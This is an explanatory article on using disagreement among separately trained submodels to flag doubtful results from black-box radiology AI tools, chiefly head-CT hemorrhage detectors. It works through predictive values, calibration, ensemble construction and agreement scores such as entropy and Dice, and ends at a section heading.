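# Agreement among submodels as a real-time confidence signal for radiology AI

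## What a radiology AI result leaves out

Radiology AI tools analyze medical images, including CT scans and mammograms, and return findings such as a suspected bleed, a suspected tumor or the outline of an organ. By December 2025, these tools made up about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026). The tools usually don't indicate how far to trust a finding on a particular scan. One proposed remedy is to run several other models, trained separately for the same task, on the same scan and check whether they agree with the tool. If they disagree, the radiologist gets a warning while the images are still on the screen.

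An elderly man comes to an emergency department after a fall, and his doctors order a head CT to check for an intracranial hemorrhage, bleeding inside the skull that can kill him if treatment comes late. An AI tool reports "no hemorrhage". The radiologist, who will read the scan anyway, sees a faint bright streak along the inner edge of the skull. It could be a thin layer of blood or only a thickened membrane, and the radiologist has to decide how much the tool's result should count. The result includes no warning if the tool was uncertain. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) quotes a radiologist in Liège describing this problem in an interview about prostate AI: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

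### What goes in and what comes out

The tool feeds the scan, a stack of image slices, into a neural network. This is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit labeled examples. The network gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The score for the answer it chooses is its softmax score, which people often read as the network's confidence. The tool raises an alert if the score for hemorrhage exceeds a cut-off that the manufacturer picks.

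Many radiology AI products give the hospital only an alert. FDA's *Product Classification* defines radiological triage software as software that prioritizes urgent scans and provides no other information from its analysis of the images. The FDA's (2023) clearance of one such head CT tool, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, is typical. The tool flags suspected bleeds in the worklist, does not mark any part of the image, and never moves a scan down the queue. Its stated use excludes ruling out findings.

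A result of "no hemorrhage" may be only the absence of a message, which looks the same whether the score fell just short of the cut-off or was close to zero. A radiologist looking at a faint streak would want to know which. Some products give more information. For example, the FDA (2026) cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines bright areas on a head CT and measures their volume. That helps with measurement, but a volume in milliliters is not a probability that the bright area is blood.

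The product is called a black box because the hospital cannot look inside it to find out more. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested an FDA-cleared hemorrhage tool that gave them a yes or no and a list of suspicious slices. They had no access to its weights, design or training data, and could not establish whether the manufacturer had trained it on the public dataset they used for their own models. Most methods for estimating a network's uncertainty need at least one of the three, so a hospital cannot apply them to a product it has bought.

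Public documents supply some of this information, but unevenly. The Annalise summary is better than most because it gives the size of the training set (over 200,000 head CT studies) and results at several cut-offs. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, about 77% of them in radiology. Only 24% of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity and 22% its specificity. The two predictive values, which come closest to answering the radiologist's question, appeared in 6.2% and 5.2% of the summaries.

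### What the accuracy figures measure

All four measures come from one table of counts. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool, RAPID ICH version 1.0, on 844 consecutive head CTs from a Danish emergency department. The tool returned suspicious slices with a mark, and they counted a scan without marks as negative. Two senior neuroradiologists decided which patients really had a bleed.

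| | Hemorrhage | No hemorrhage | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marked the scan | 55 | 203 | 258 |
| Tool left the scan unmarked | 8 | 578 | 586 |
| All scans | 63 | 781 | 844 |

Prevalence is the share of scanned patients who have the condition (63 of 844, or 7.5%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool marks (55 of 63, or 87.3%), and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves unmarked (578 of 781, or 74.0%). Sensitivity and specificity start from the true diagnosis, which the radiologist does not have. The predictive values start from the tool's result. Positive predictive value is the share of marked scans that show a bleed (55 of 258, or 21.3%), and negative predictive value is the share of unmarked scans that are free of one (578 of 586, or 98.6%).

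Accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is the least helpful number here. The tool was right on 633 of 844 scans, or 75%. A program that labeled every scan "no hemorrhage" would have been right on 92.5% of them but missed every hemorrhage.

For the man who fell, the negative predictive value looks like the answer. Before the tool ran, his chance of a bleed was about 7.5%, if he resembles the Danish patients. After an unmarked result it is 8 in 586, or 1.4%. But this figure moves with prevalence, even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed:

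negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

At Stanford, Fang and colleagues found hemorrhage on 6.5% of emergency head CTs and 34.8% of inpatient head CTs. Using the inpatient figure in the formula with the Danish sensitivity and specificity lowers the negative predictive value to about 92%. Roughly one unmarked scan in twelve would then contain a bleed, compared with one in 73 in the Danish emergency department. Positive results, by contrast, are more reliable where bleeds are more common. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. They calculated that a positive result would be right 49.6% of the time in emergency departments where bleeds are uncommon and 89.1% of the time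 among high-risk trauma patients.

Even a figure corrected for prevalence is an average over very different scans. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2024) evaluated the commercial tool Viz.ai ICH on 4,203 scans and reported a sensitivity of 85% overall, 94% for bleeds within the brain tissue, and 44% for bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. Poor sensitivity to a rare type of bleed has little effect on the average, and only 2 of the 63 Danish bleeds were in the ventricles alone. Small bleeds are also easier to miss. Those that RAPID ICH missed in Denmark measured up to about 6 millimeters. A result of "no hemorrhage" is therefore strong evidence against a large bleed in the brain tissue but much weaker evidence against a thin streak of blood at the edge of the skull, and the tool's output is identical in both cases.

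A tool's average accuracy can also differ from one setting to another. The FDA clearance for version 1.0 of RAPID ICH reported a specificity of 94.3%, but the Danish hospital measured 74%. Antulov and colleagues suggest that their patients' age (median 67) contributed to the lower figure, since calcium deposits that can be mistaken for blood become more common with age.

### Ranking and calibration

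The manufacturer could help by releasing the score, but that would not necessarily fix all these problems, because a score can be good in two ways and may have only one of them.

Discrimination is how well a tool ranks scans with a bleed above scans without one. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. If a tool gives 100 scans a score of 0.10 for hemorrhage, about ten of them should show one.

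*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's AUROC can stay the same even when its risk estimates are far too low. If a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, dividing every estimate by 100 doesn't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't change the AUROC. But a woman with a 90% risk would then have a score of 0.009, and anyone who read that as a probability would advise her against the surgery she needs.

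The Annalise cut-offs range from 0.008 to 0.052 for bleeds in the ventricles, and are 0.20 and 0.32 for bleeds within the brain tissue. A score of 0.1 is therefore well above the cut-off for the first finding and well below it for the second. The published sensitivity and specificity can't show whether 0.1 means a 10% chance of either, because both would stay the same if the company rescaled its scores and cut-offs together. In *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain that most radiology benchmarks also ignore calibration and reward ranking, although clinicians read a probability as a level of risk.

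The same distinction applies to agreement among several models. Error detection means separating a tool's wrong results from its right ones without knowing the true diagnosis. For this, agreement only has to rank results, so that wrong ones tend to get less agreement than right ones. Telling a radiologist that a result has an 80% chance of being right is a stronger claim, and neither agreement among four of five models nor a score of 0.8 establishes it.

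### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a calibrated score leaves open why a result is doubtful, and the reason affects what anyone can do about it.

Some uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric, comes from the image itself. A tiny bleed may brighten only a few pixels, and a calcium deposit or a tumor can look as bright as blood. More training examples cannot supply detail that the scanner never recorded, though thinner slices or a later scan might.

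Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training set held too few images like the one being read, even though that image may be clear to a person. Lin and colleagues point out in their critique of benchmarks that common conditions dominate most datasets, so a model can have high overall accuracy and still fail consistently on rare ones. Distribution shift, a difference between the patients, scanners or protocols in use and those behind the training data, causes the same problem. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review from another field of medical imaging, warns that AI output can look very reliable on uncommon lesions and on images from new types of device. More training data of the relevant kind can reduce this uncertainty.

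It is hard to tell from outside a black box whether the image or the model is at fault, but the Danish study offers some evidence. The neuroradiologists and a first-year resident read the same 5-millimeter slices that went to the tool. The neuroradiologists agreed with each other on 842 of 844 scans. The resident found 60 of the 63 bleeds and had 72 false positives, compared with the tool's 203. The most frequent causes of the tool's false positives were thickening of the membrane around the brain (71 scans) and calcium in the choroid plexus, a tissue inside the ventricles (58 scans). Trained people could sort these out from the images, so the fault was mostly in the model. However, the counts would not include a bleed too faint for the neuroradiologists to see, so the images may have been less conclusive than these results suggest.

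### Why checking finished reports comes too late

Hospitals that monitor their AI tools mostly do so by comparing past results with labels that radiologists assign by hand. This is slow, and Fang and colleagues note that it usually covers only a small fraction of scans. Language models can now extract the diagnosis from a finished radiology report, which removes much of the labor, but the comparison still has to wait until the radiologist has reached a diagnosis and written the report.

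Using the report as the answer key has a further problem. Suppose the radiologist gives in to the "no hemorrhage" result, dismisses the streak and reports a normal scan. The report now matches the tool's result, so the comparison counts the case as a success. The mistake is discovered only if the man returns sicker or someone rereads his images.

An expert rereading like the Danish one avoids that problem but takes a long time. The scans dated from the summer of 2021, and the results appeared in January 2026, when version 3.0 of the software was already out. Such a study can help a hospital decide whether to buy or keep a tool, but it cannot help the 8 patients whose bleeds the tool missed. In the manufacturer's test, Annalise took about 82 seconds to deliver a result. A warning about a particular scan has to arrive about that quickly, before the true diagnosis is known.

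### From submodels to a flag

Agreement among models can meet both conditions because it requires only the scan and the tool's answer. The tool being checked is called the primary model. A monitoring ensemble, a set of submodels trained for the same task, runs alongside the primary model and checks its result without replacing it. Fang and colleagues used an ensemble of five submodels.

Each submodel analyzes the man's scan and answers yes or no. The software calculates the agreement level, the share of submodels that give the same answer as the primary model. If the primary model and one of the five submodels return "no hemorrhage" and the other four return "hemorrhage", the agreement level is 20%. When agreement falls below a threshold the hospital chose in advance, the radiologist sees a flag, which means that confidence in the AI result for this case is reduced. The radiologist can then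 set the AI result aside and read the scan in the ordinary way, which is called deferral, and re-examine the streak with more suspicion. If there turns out to be no blood, the primary model was right and the flag was a false alarm.

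## Building the submodels

Agreement with the primary model is evidence only if the submodels could have disagreed. Five copies of one network would agree on every scan, including the ones they got wrong, so the members of an ensemble have to differ. Common ways to make them differ are to start the training from different random numbers, hold back a different part of the data from each model, vary the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers), or use different training data. These methods vary a lot in the resources they require and in how independent they make the submodels.

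### Random starting points

A network's weights are random when training begins. Many different sets of weights fit the same labeled examples about equally well, and the starting weights largely determine which set the network ends up with. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used this variation in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks of the same design, five by default, on the entire training set, each with its own random starting weights and random order of examples, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

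Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a separate random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. If the set and each sample have N examples, a given example has a 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N chance of appearing in a sample. This is about 63% when N is large, so each network misses more than a third of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Random starting weights already make the networks differ, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

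*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) investigated why random starts work so well. Using standard sets of everyday photographs, it compared separately started networks with variants of a single training run that took less computation to produce: snapshots from earlier in the run, copies with some connections randomly switched off, and copies with slightly altered weights. The variants often had quite different weights but gave much the same answers, while separately started networks disagreed far more at similar accuracy.

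Each member of a deep ensemble needs its own full training run. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used only three members because training each network to outline brain tumors took about 29 hours.

### Cross-validation folds

nnU-Net, a widely used program for training networks that outline organs and tumors, splits the training data into five parts, called folds. It trains five networks, each on four of the folds, and tests each network on the remaining fold. This procedure, called cross-validation, is meant to estimate accuracy, but it also produces an ensemble without extra training, and many researchers treat disagreement among the five networks as a measure of uncertainty. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty and found that seven described cross-validation folds as a deep ensemble.

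A submodel can disagree with the others because of how the training data was split. Suppose the training set contains a few bleeds of a rare type and most of them fall in one fold. The submodel trained without that fold may disagree on the next such bleed because it had too few examples, even though the image is clear and the full training set would have been enough.

Kirscher and colleagues compared five folds with five random starts on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and photographs of the retina. The combined outlines were about equally accurate, but random starts gave better-calibrated scores on all three datasets. Random starts were also slightly better at identifying poor outlines. A measure of the error that remains as the most doubtful cases go to a human fell from 9.7 to 9.3, from 4.6 to 4.4 and from 5.7 to 5.5, though none of these differences was statistically significant. *Lost in the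 Folds* recommends random starts for detecting failures, but the improvement in calibration is stronger evidence for doing the extra training runs. On two of the datasets, disagreement among the folds better matched the places where human experts disagreed.

### Different architectures and different data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared most of these methods on one scale. They collected 82 models that classify everyday photographs and paired each with a standard network, counting the images that only one of the two got right. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison, they mostly used models that were right on 74% to 78% of the images. A new random start changed the errors least, followed in increasing order by new training settings, a new architecture, a new training objective and a separately collected dataset.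 Combining the standard network (76.5% accurate) with one trained very differently (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%, which was possible only because the two often failed on different images.

Medical images seem to leave less room for this. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how far outlining models fail on the same cases. They scored each outline by its overlap with the experts' outline and counted roughly the worst third of scores as failures. Then they converted the correlation between the models' failures into an effective size:

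effective size = M ÷ [1 + (M − 1) × ρ]

Here M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between the failures of any two. If the failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and five models count as five. If the models always fail together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7, and adding more can never bring the total to 2. The result is a statistical equivalent and depends on where one draws the line for failure, but it allows comparisons such as these from Choi and colleagues:

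| Models | Task | Number of models | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net folds | Optic cup, retinal photographs | 5 | 1.26 |
| Different pretrained networks | Optic cup, retinal photographs | 4 | 2.42 |
| Different pretrained networks | Optic disc, retinal photographs | 4 | 2.92 |
| Different pretrained networks | Polyps, endoscopy images | 4 | 1.56 |
| Two public organ-outlining systems | Abdominal CT | 3 | 1.07 |
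| Two public organ-outlining systems | Abdominal MRI | 3 | 1.27 |

On the optic cup, four different networks had an effective size of 2.42, almost twice that of five folds. Part of that advantage came from keeping the pretrained networks frozen and training only a small final layer on the medical task. Networks that start out different can become more alike as they learn from the same images. Training the whole networks on the retinal photographs reduced the effective size to between 1.6 and 1.8, although on polyps it hardly changed.

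The organ-outlining systems show that submodels with different product names may not be independent. TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator both belong to the nnU-Net family, and MRSegmentator was trained partly on labels made with TotalSegmentator's help. On CT, three models from these two systems were equivalent to barely more than one independent model.

A new architecture requires one more training run and some engineering but no new labels. New training data can make the submodels more independent, but it is the most expensive option because someone has to collect and label the scans.

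### Inside the product or beside it

The manufacturer of a hemorrhage tool can use any of these methods because it has the training data and can retrain its own network as often as it likes. The product's answer is then usually the average of the networks' outputs, and the disagreement among them is a by-product.

A hospital that bought the tool as a black box can't apply these methods to it, but it can train its own networks for the same task on whatever labeled scans it can get and run them alongside the product as a monitoring ensemble. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* likens this to a second opinion.

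The two arrangements measure somewhat different things. Disagreement among submodels inside the product shows that the manufacturer's data and design don't settle the case. These submodels share that data and design, so a gap in the data is likely to cause errors in all of them. A monitoring ensemble may have been trained on different scans, and in the study of everyday photographs, changing the training data did the most to make models' errors differ. But the ensemble's disagreement with the product can just as easily come from its own weakness. If its submodels are much less accurate than the product, they will be wrong in most of the cases where they disagree with it.

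### The Stanford recipe

The hemorrhage monitor that Fang and colleagues built at Stanford is an ensemble of the outside kind. They trained it on 18,370 head CT studies, about 41% of which showed a bleed. The studies came from a public dataset that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) assembled for a 2019 competition. According to RSNA, more than 60 volunteer radiologists labeled over 25,000 head CTs for the dataset.

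Two of the five networks are ResNets, with 101 and 152 layers, and three are DenseNets, with 121, 169 and 201 layers. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, while a DenseNet passes each layer's output to all the later layers in its block. All five were pretrained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, so their weights already responded to edges and textures.

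Photographs are flat and a CT is a stack of slices, so the team had to convert the networks from two dimensions to three, using a technique called inflation. A network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across it. Inflation turns a 3 × 3 filter into a 3 × 3 × 3 one by stacking three copies of it along the depth of the CT. It also divides the weights by three, so that the new filter responds to three identical slices as the original did to a single image. Training on the head CTs then adapts the filters to real changes from slice to slice.

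Before training, the software turned all the scans to the same orientation, rescaled the slices to 0.45 millimeters per pixel, and cropped or padded them to 512 × 512 pixels. It did not change the spacing between slices. The networks went through the training set 100 times on a server with four graphics processors, using a random block of 30 neighboring slices from each scan. *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* reports that scans in the RSNA dataset average about 35 slices, so a block usually covered most of the head.

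For a new patient, each network moves a 30-slice window through the scan and produces a softmax score for hemorrhage at each position. The software averages these scores and converts the average into that submodel's yes-or-no vote.

Averaging the window scores could miss small bleeds on long scans. Suppose the windows score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 because only the first contains the bleed. The average is 0.4, which a cut-off of 0.5 would label "no hemorrhage". Taking the highest score would catch this bleed, but it would also let a single bright calcium deposit determine the vote.

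The five submodels share their ImageNet training, head CTs, labels and image preparation. They differ mainly in architecture, which makes models moderately independent of one another on everyday photographs. These five are probably more independent than five training runs of one network would be, but much less independent than five networks trained on separate datasets.

### How many submodels and how much data

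Fang and colleagues also varied how they built the submodels to find out which choices mattered. They judged each version by how well it detected the primary model's errors, counting low agreement as a positive test. Sensitivity is then the share of the primary model's errors that have low agreement, and positive predictive value is the share of low-agreement cases that are errors. One summary score combined these two measures over all possible thresholds, and another combined specificity and negative predictive value in the same way.

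With the FDA-cleared tool as the primary model, the first score rose as the ensemble grew from one submodel to four and then leveled off, while the second kept rising up to five. With an open-source primary model, both scores were still rising at five. The team suggests starting with four or five submodels, but it tested no larger ensemble, so it's unclear from these results whether five is enough. Some of the gain may also come from finer gradations, since five submodels allow six levels of agreement and one allows only two.

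More training data also helped, but the team has given two figures for where the gains level off. In the 2025 preprint, the figure is about 10,000 studies, a little over half the dataset. In their 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues write that gains begin to level off after roughly 25% of the data, or about 4,600 studies. The team tested only four dataset sizes in the preprint (918, 4,592, 9,185 and 18,370 studies), too few to locate a plateau precisely. The brief summarizes a later journal version of the work, so a revised analysis may also explain the difference. The two figures differ by more than 5,000 labeled scans, and the larger one is safer for a hospital to plan around.

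The team also compared the large networks with a set of small networks, ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Large networks trained on all the data generally did best and those trained on 5% of the data did worst, as expected for flexible models with few examples to learn from. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because two networks appear in both sets and the small set has no DenseNets.

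The ranking changed when only 5% of patients had a bleed. Small networks trained on just 918 studies scored highest of the four combinations of network size and training data. In the preprint's discussion, Fang and colleagues also describe large networks trained on 25% of the data as a good choice at this prevalence. They think the large networks had overfitted to a training set in which two in five scans showed a bleed.

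The experiment doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. The team created the 5% setting by resampling the same test scans, so each network's output for a given scan stayed the same while the mix of errors changed. The preprint's counts imply that missed bleeds make up most of the cleared tool's errors at 30% prevalence and that false positives outnumber them at 5%. A network that labels scans "hemorrhage" too readily will agree with those false positives instead of exposing them. But all the training subsets had the same 41% prevalence, including the small one that did best. Training submodels on a set with few bleeds would be a more direct test. Until someone runs it, a hospital can't assume that the best ensemble for its inpatients is also the best for its emergency department.

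### A new set of labels for each task

Training the submodels takes thousands of labels, although the monitor needs none while it runs. An ensemble trained to find bleeds can't check a tool that looks for lung nodules, so each task needs its own labels. For many findings, no public dataset is comparable to the RSNA one, and even that was released under a non-commercial license (RSNA, 2020).

Fang and colleagues expect two developments to ease the problem. Language models can extract diagnoses from old reports for use as training labels, and a large network first trained on unlabeled scans may need only a small labeled set for each new task.

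Both shortcuts could make the submodels less independent. Labels from reports include the radiologists' mistakes and any of the AI tool's mistakes that they accepted, so the submodels could learn to repeat the errors they are supposed to catch. Building all five submodels on one large pretrained network carries a similar risk. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, models that shared a pretrained network had the most similar results. On the optic cup, their quality scores correlated at about 0.87, even after further training of the whole network.

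### Independence from the primary model

For the monitor, the submodels' independence from the product matters as much as their independence from one another. At Stanford, their independence from the product is unknown because the FDA-cleared tool's training data is undisclosed and may include the RSNA scans used to train the submodels. The license should have prevented a commercial developer from using those scans, but if the tool was trained on them, it and the submodels may have picked up the same labeling errors and gaps.

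Fang and colleagues had more control over the open-source primary model. It had finished second in the RSNA competition after training on the full dataset, so they retrained it on half of the studies and used the other half for the submodels. But both halves came from the same hospitals, and the same group of volunteers had labeled them under the same rules, so this is closer to training on different folds than to training on a separately collected dataset.

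All 2,919 test scans came from Stanford, which also contributed to the RSNA dataset, as did Thomas Jefferson University Hospital and the Universidade Federal de São Paulo. The submodels had therefore probably learned from some scans from the same hospital as the test scans. They may be less accurate at a hospital that contributed nothing to the dataset, and that hospital would need its own labeled scans to find out.

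## Turning several outputs into one agreement score

Once the submodels have analyzed a scan, the software has to reduce their outputs to one number before it can decide whether to flag the case. Several methods exist, and they can rank the same two patients in opposite order.

Suppose the primary model returns "positive" for hemorrhage in two patients, and five submodels give these probabilities of a bleed:

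| | Submodel 1 | Submodel 2 | Submodel 3 | Submodel 4 | Submodel 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.570 |
| Patient B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.788 |

For patient A, all five submodels estimate the probability of a bleed at slightly above 50%. For patient B, four estimate it at nearly 100% and the fifth at 20%.

### Counting votes

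The agreement level needs only yes-or-no answers:

agreement level = number of submodels that give the primary model's answer ÷ number of submodels

With a cut-off of 0.5, all five submodels vote "positive" for patient A and four do for patient B. The agreement scores are 100% and 80%, so B looks more doubtful. Fang and colleagues used this score at Stanford. It is easy to explain to a radiologist, and it doesn't require submodels with different architectures to produce probabilities on a common scale.

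The vote-based score is also coarse because it has only six possible levels. A hospital may find no threshold that flags the most doubtful tenth of its scans. At Stanford, more than half of the test scans had 100% agreement with the FDA-cleared tool, so the score can't rank those scans against each other.

Five votes are also a small sample. If 80% of all the networks a hospital could have trained would agree with the primary model on a scan, five drawn at random would still all agree with it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

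A unanimous vote can be much more sensitive to the cut-off than a split one. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.56 would reduce patient A's agreement level from 100% to 60%, and raising it to 0.61 would reduce the level to 0%. Patient B's level would stay at 80% throughout.

### Using the probabilities

The other scores for a yes-or-no diagnosis require probabilities from the submodels. A hospital has these even if the primary model is a black box, because it runs the submodels itself. In the formulas below, M is the number of submodels, p₁ to p_M are their probabilities, and p̄ is the mean probability.

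The standard deviation measures how widely the submodels are spread around their mean:

standard deviation = √{[(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] ÷ M}

It is 0.019 for patient A and 0.295 for patient B. A high value indicates doubt.

The distance of the mean from 0.5 measures how far the ensemble as a whole is from a toss-up:

distance = |p̄ − 0.5|

Here a low value indicates doubt. Patient A's distance is 0.07 and patient B's is 0.288, so this score makes A the doubtful case.

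These two scores don't always conflict. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) applied both to an ensemble of 15 submodels and illustrated them with two real patients. The submodels' outputs had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for a 57-year-old man, and a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for a 51-year-old man. The younger man's result was more doubtful on both scores, and his biopsy showed no clinically significant cancer.

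Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The result, in bits, ranges from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to a maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. The entropy of the mean, H(p̄), is 0.99 for patient A and 0.75 for patient B. With only two possible answers, this score ranks cases in the same order as the distance from 0.5. It becomes useful in its own right when there are more answers, such as several types of bleed, because the formula extends to a sum over all of them.

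Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the mean entropy of the submodels:

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] ÷ M

The subtraction removes the uncertainty within each submodel's output and leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the submodels. For patient A, the submodels' mean entropy is 0.985 bits, almost as much as the entropy of their averaged output, so the mutual information is only about 0.001 bits. For patient B, the mean entropy is only 0.415 bits, so the mutual information is 0.33 bits.

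| Score | What each submodel must supply | Patient A | Patient B | More doubtful patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement level | Yes or no | 100% | 80% | B |
| Standard deviation | Probability | 0.019 | 0.295 | B |
| Distance of the mean from 0.5 | Probability | 0.07 | 0.288 | A |
| Entropy of the mean | Probability | 0.99 bits | 0.75 bits | A |
| Mutual information | Probability | 0.001 bits | 0.33 bits | B |

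### Why the order reverses

Patient A's submodels agree that the case is borderline. Voting loses this information because it turns 0.55 and 0.97 into the same "yes".

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, describe the same situation with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained classifier will predict heads on every flip and be wrong on 45% of them. A committee of such classifiers would agree on every flip, and more training would not improve their predictions.

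If the mean probabilities were calibrated, a "positive" result would be wrong for 43% of patients like A and 21% of patients like B. A radiologist should then worry more about patient A, whose unanimous vote would be misleading. But calibration is a big assumption. Patient B's mean of 0.788 combines four submodels that average 0.935 with one at 0.20, and the right answer depends on whether the submodel at 0.20 detected something the others missed.

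Mutual information and the standard deviation are better suited than the entropy of the mean to finding cases that the training data did not cover well enough. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that the entropy of the mean is high both for these cases and for ambiguous images. That is a drawback when choosing which scans to label next, since labeling more scans like patient A's may not improve the submodels.

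For a radiologist about to rely on a result, however, a flag should respond to problems with either the image or the training set, because a missed bleed does the same harm in both cases. This favors the entropy of the mean, at least on familiar kinds of scan. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) also reports that mutual information was the weakest of three scores at ranking errors on one set of thyroid images.

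Mutual information can also understate disagreement when submodels differ but are all unsure, a problem Gillis and Trappenberg describe. Suppose two submodels give 0.35 and three give 0.65. The vote is 3 to 2, closer than patient B's, but the mutual information is only 0.06 bits, about a fifth of patient B's.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers a split based on variance, partly because mutual information doesn't reach its maximum under complete ignorance:

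p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of p × (1 − p) over the submodels + variance of p among the submodels

Almost all of patient A's total of 0.245 comes from the first term, the submodels' own uncertainty. For patient B, disagreement accounts for 0.087 of the total of 0.167, or about half. The disagreement term is the variance, so a hospital that already computes the standard deviation can square it to get this term.

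Sadib and colleagues use both kinds of score. They send an image to a radiologist if its mutual information is above a threshold or its mean probability falls in a middle range. Across five versions of their ensemble, the mutual information threshold ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0111. These values are about 0.69 times as large as they would be in bits, because they calculate entropy with natural logarithms.

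Patient B, at 0.23 on that scale, would go to a radiologist under any of the five versions. Patient A, at 0.0007, would pass this check every time, but the mean of 0.57 would fall in the middle range in four of the five. In the fifth, the range ended at 0.55, so patient A would get an automatic recommendation. These thresholds are for another disease, but they show that the second check can catch a case like patient A's only if the middle range is wide enough.

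### Comparing the submodels with the primary model

Of these five scores, only the agreement level uses the primary model's answer. This matters a lot when the ensemble monitors a separate black-box model, but not when the primary result is the average of the submodels, as in the prostate study.

Suppose the primary model returns "positive" for a third patient and all five submodels give a probability of 0.05. The standard deviation and mutual information are both 0, the distance from 0.5 is 0.45, and the entropy of the mean is 0.29 bits. All four measures indicate high confidence, but the agreement level is 0%.

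One remedy is to average the probabilities that the submodels assign to the primary model's answer, which gives p̄ for a positive result and 1 − p̄ for a negative one. The score is 0.57 for patient A, 0.79 for patient B and 0.05 for the third patient, who would therefore be flagged first. This score is much finer than a vote, but unlike a vote, it assumes that the submodels' probabilities are comparable.

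### Scores for outlines

A tool that outlines an organ or tumor gives a shape, so two submodels can agree in part. The usual measure of overlap is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × volume inside both outlines ÷ (volume of one outline + volume of the other)

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. Two outlines of 10 milliliters each that share 8 milliliters have a Dice score of 0.8, which is twice the shared volume (16) divided by the sum of the two volumes (20).

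Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, average the Dice score over every pair of submodels:

average pairwise Dice = sum of the Dice scores of all pairs ÷ [M × (M − 1) ÷ 2]

Five submodels make ten pairs. The calculation requires only the finished outlines, which give a yes-or-no answer for each point in the image. If the submodels' probabilities are available, the software could instead compute the entropy at each point and average it over the scan. Zenk and colleagues warn that this average can penalize large organs, because uncertainty tends to concentrate along borders and large organs have longer borders.

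The ten values can also be summarized by their median, minimum or maximum, which Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023) tried alongside the average in *AI in the Loop*. In an outlining version of the patient B example, four submodels overlap one another at 0.9 and each overlaps the fifth at only 0.2. Six pairs score 0.9 and four score 0.2, so the average is 0.62, the minimum is 0.2, and the median and maximum are both 0.9.

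For kidney tumors on MRI, Gottlich and colleagues flagged scans with an agreement score below 0.825, a threshold they took from the agreement between human experts. The average and the minimum would flag this case, but the median would not, because it ignores the one submodel that disagrees.

Like the standard deviation, average pairwise Dice compares the submodels only with one another, so it doesn't check a separate primary model. To do that, the software should average the Dice scores between the primary model's outline and each submodel's.

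### Judging a score by the errors it finds

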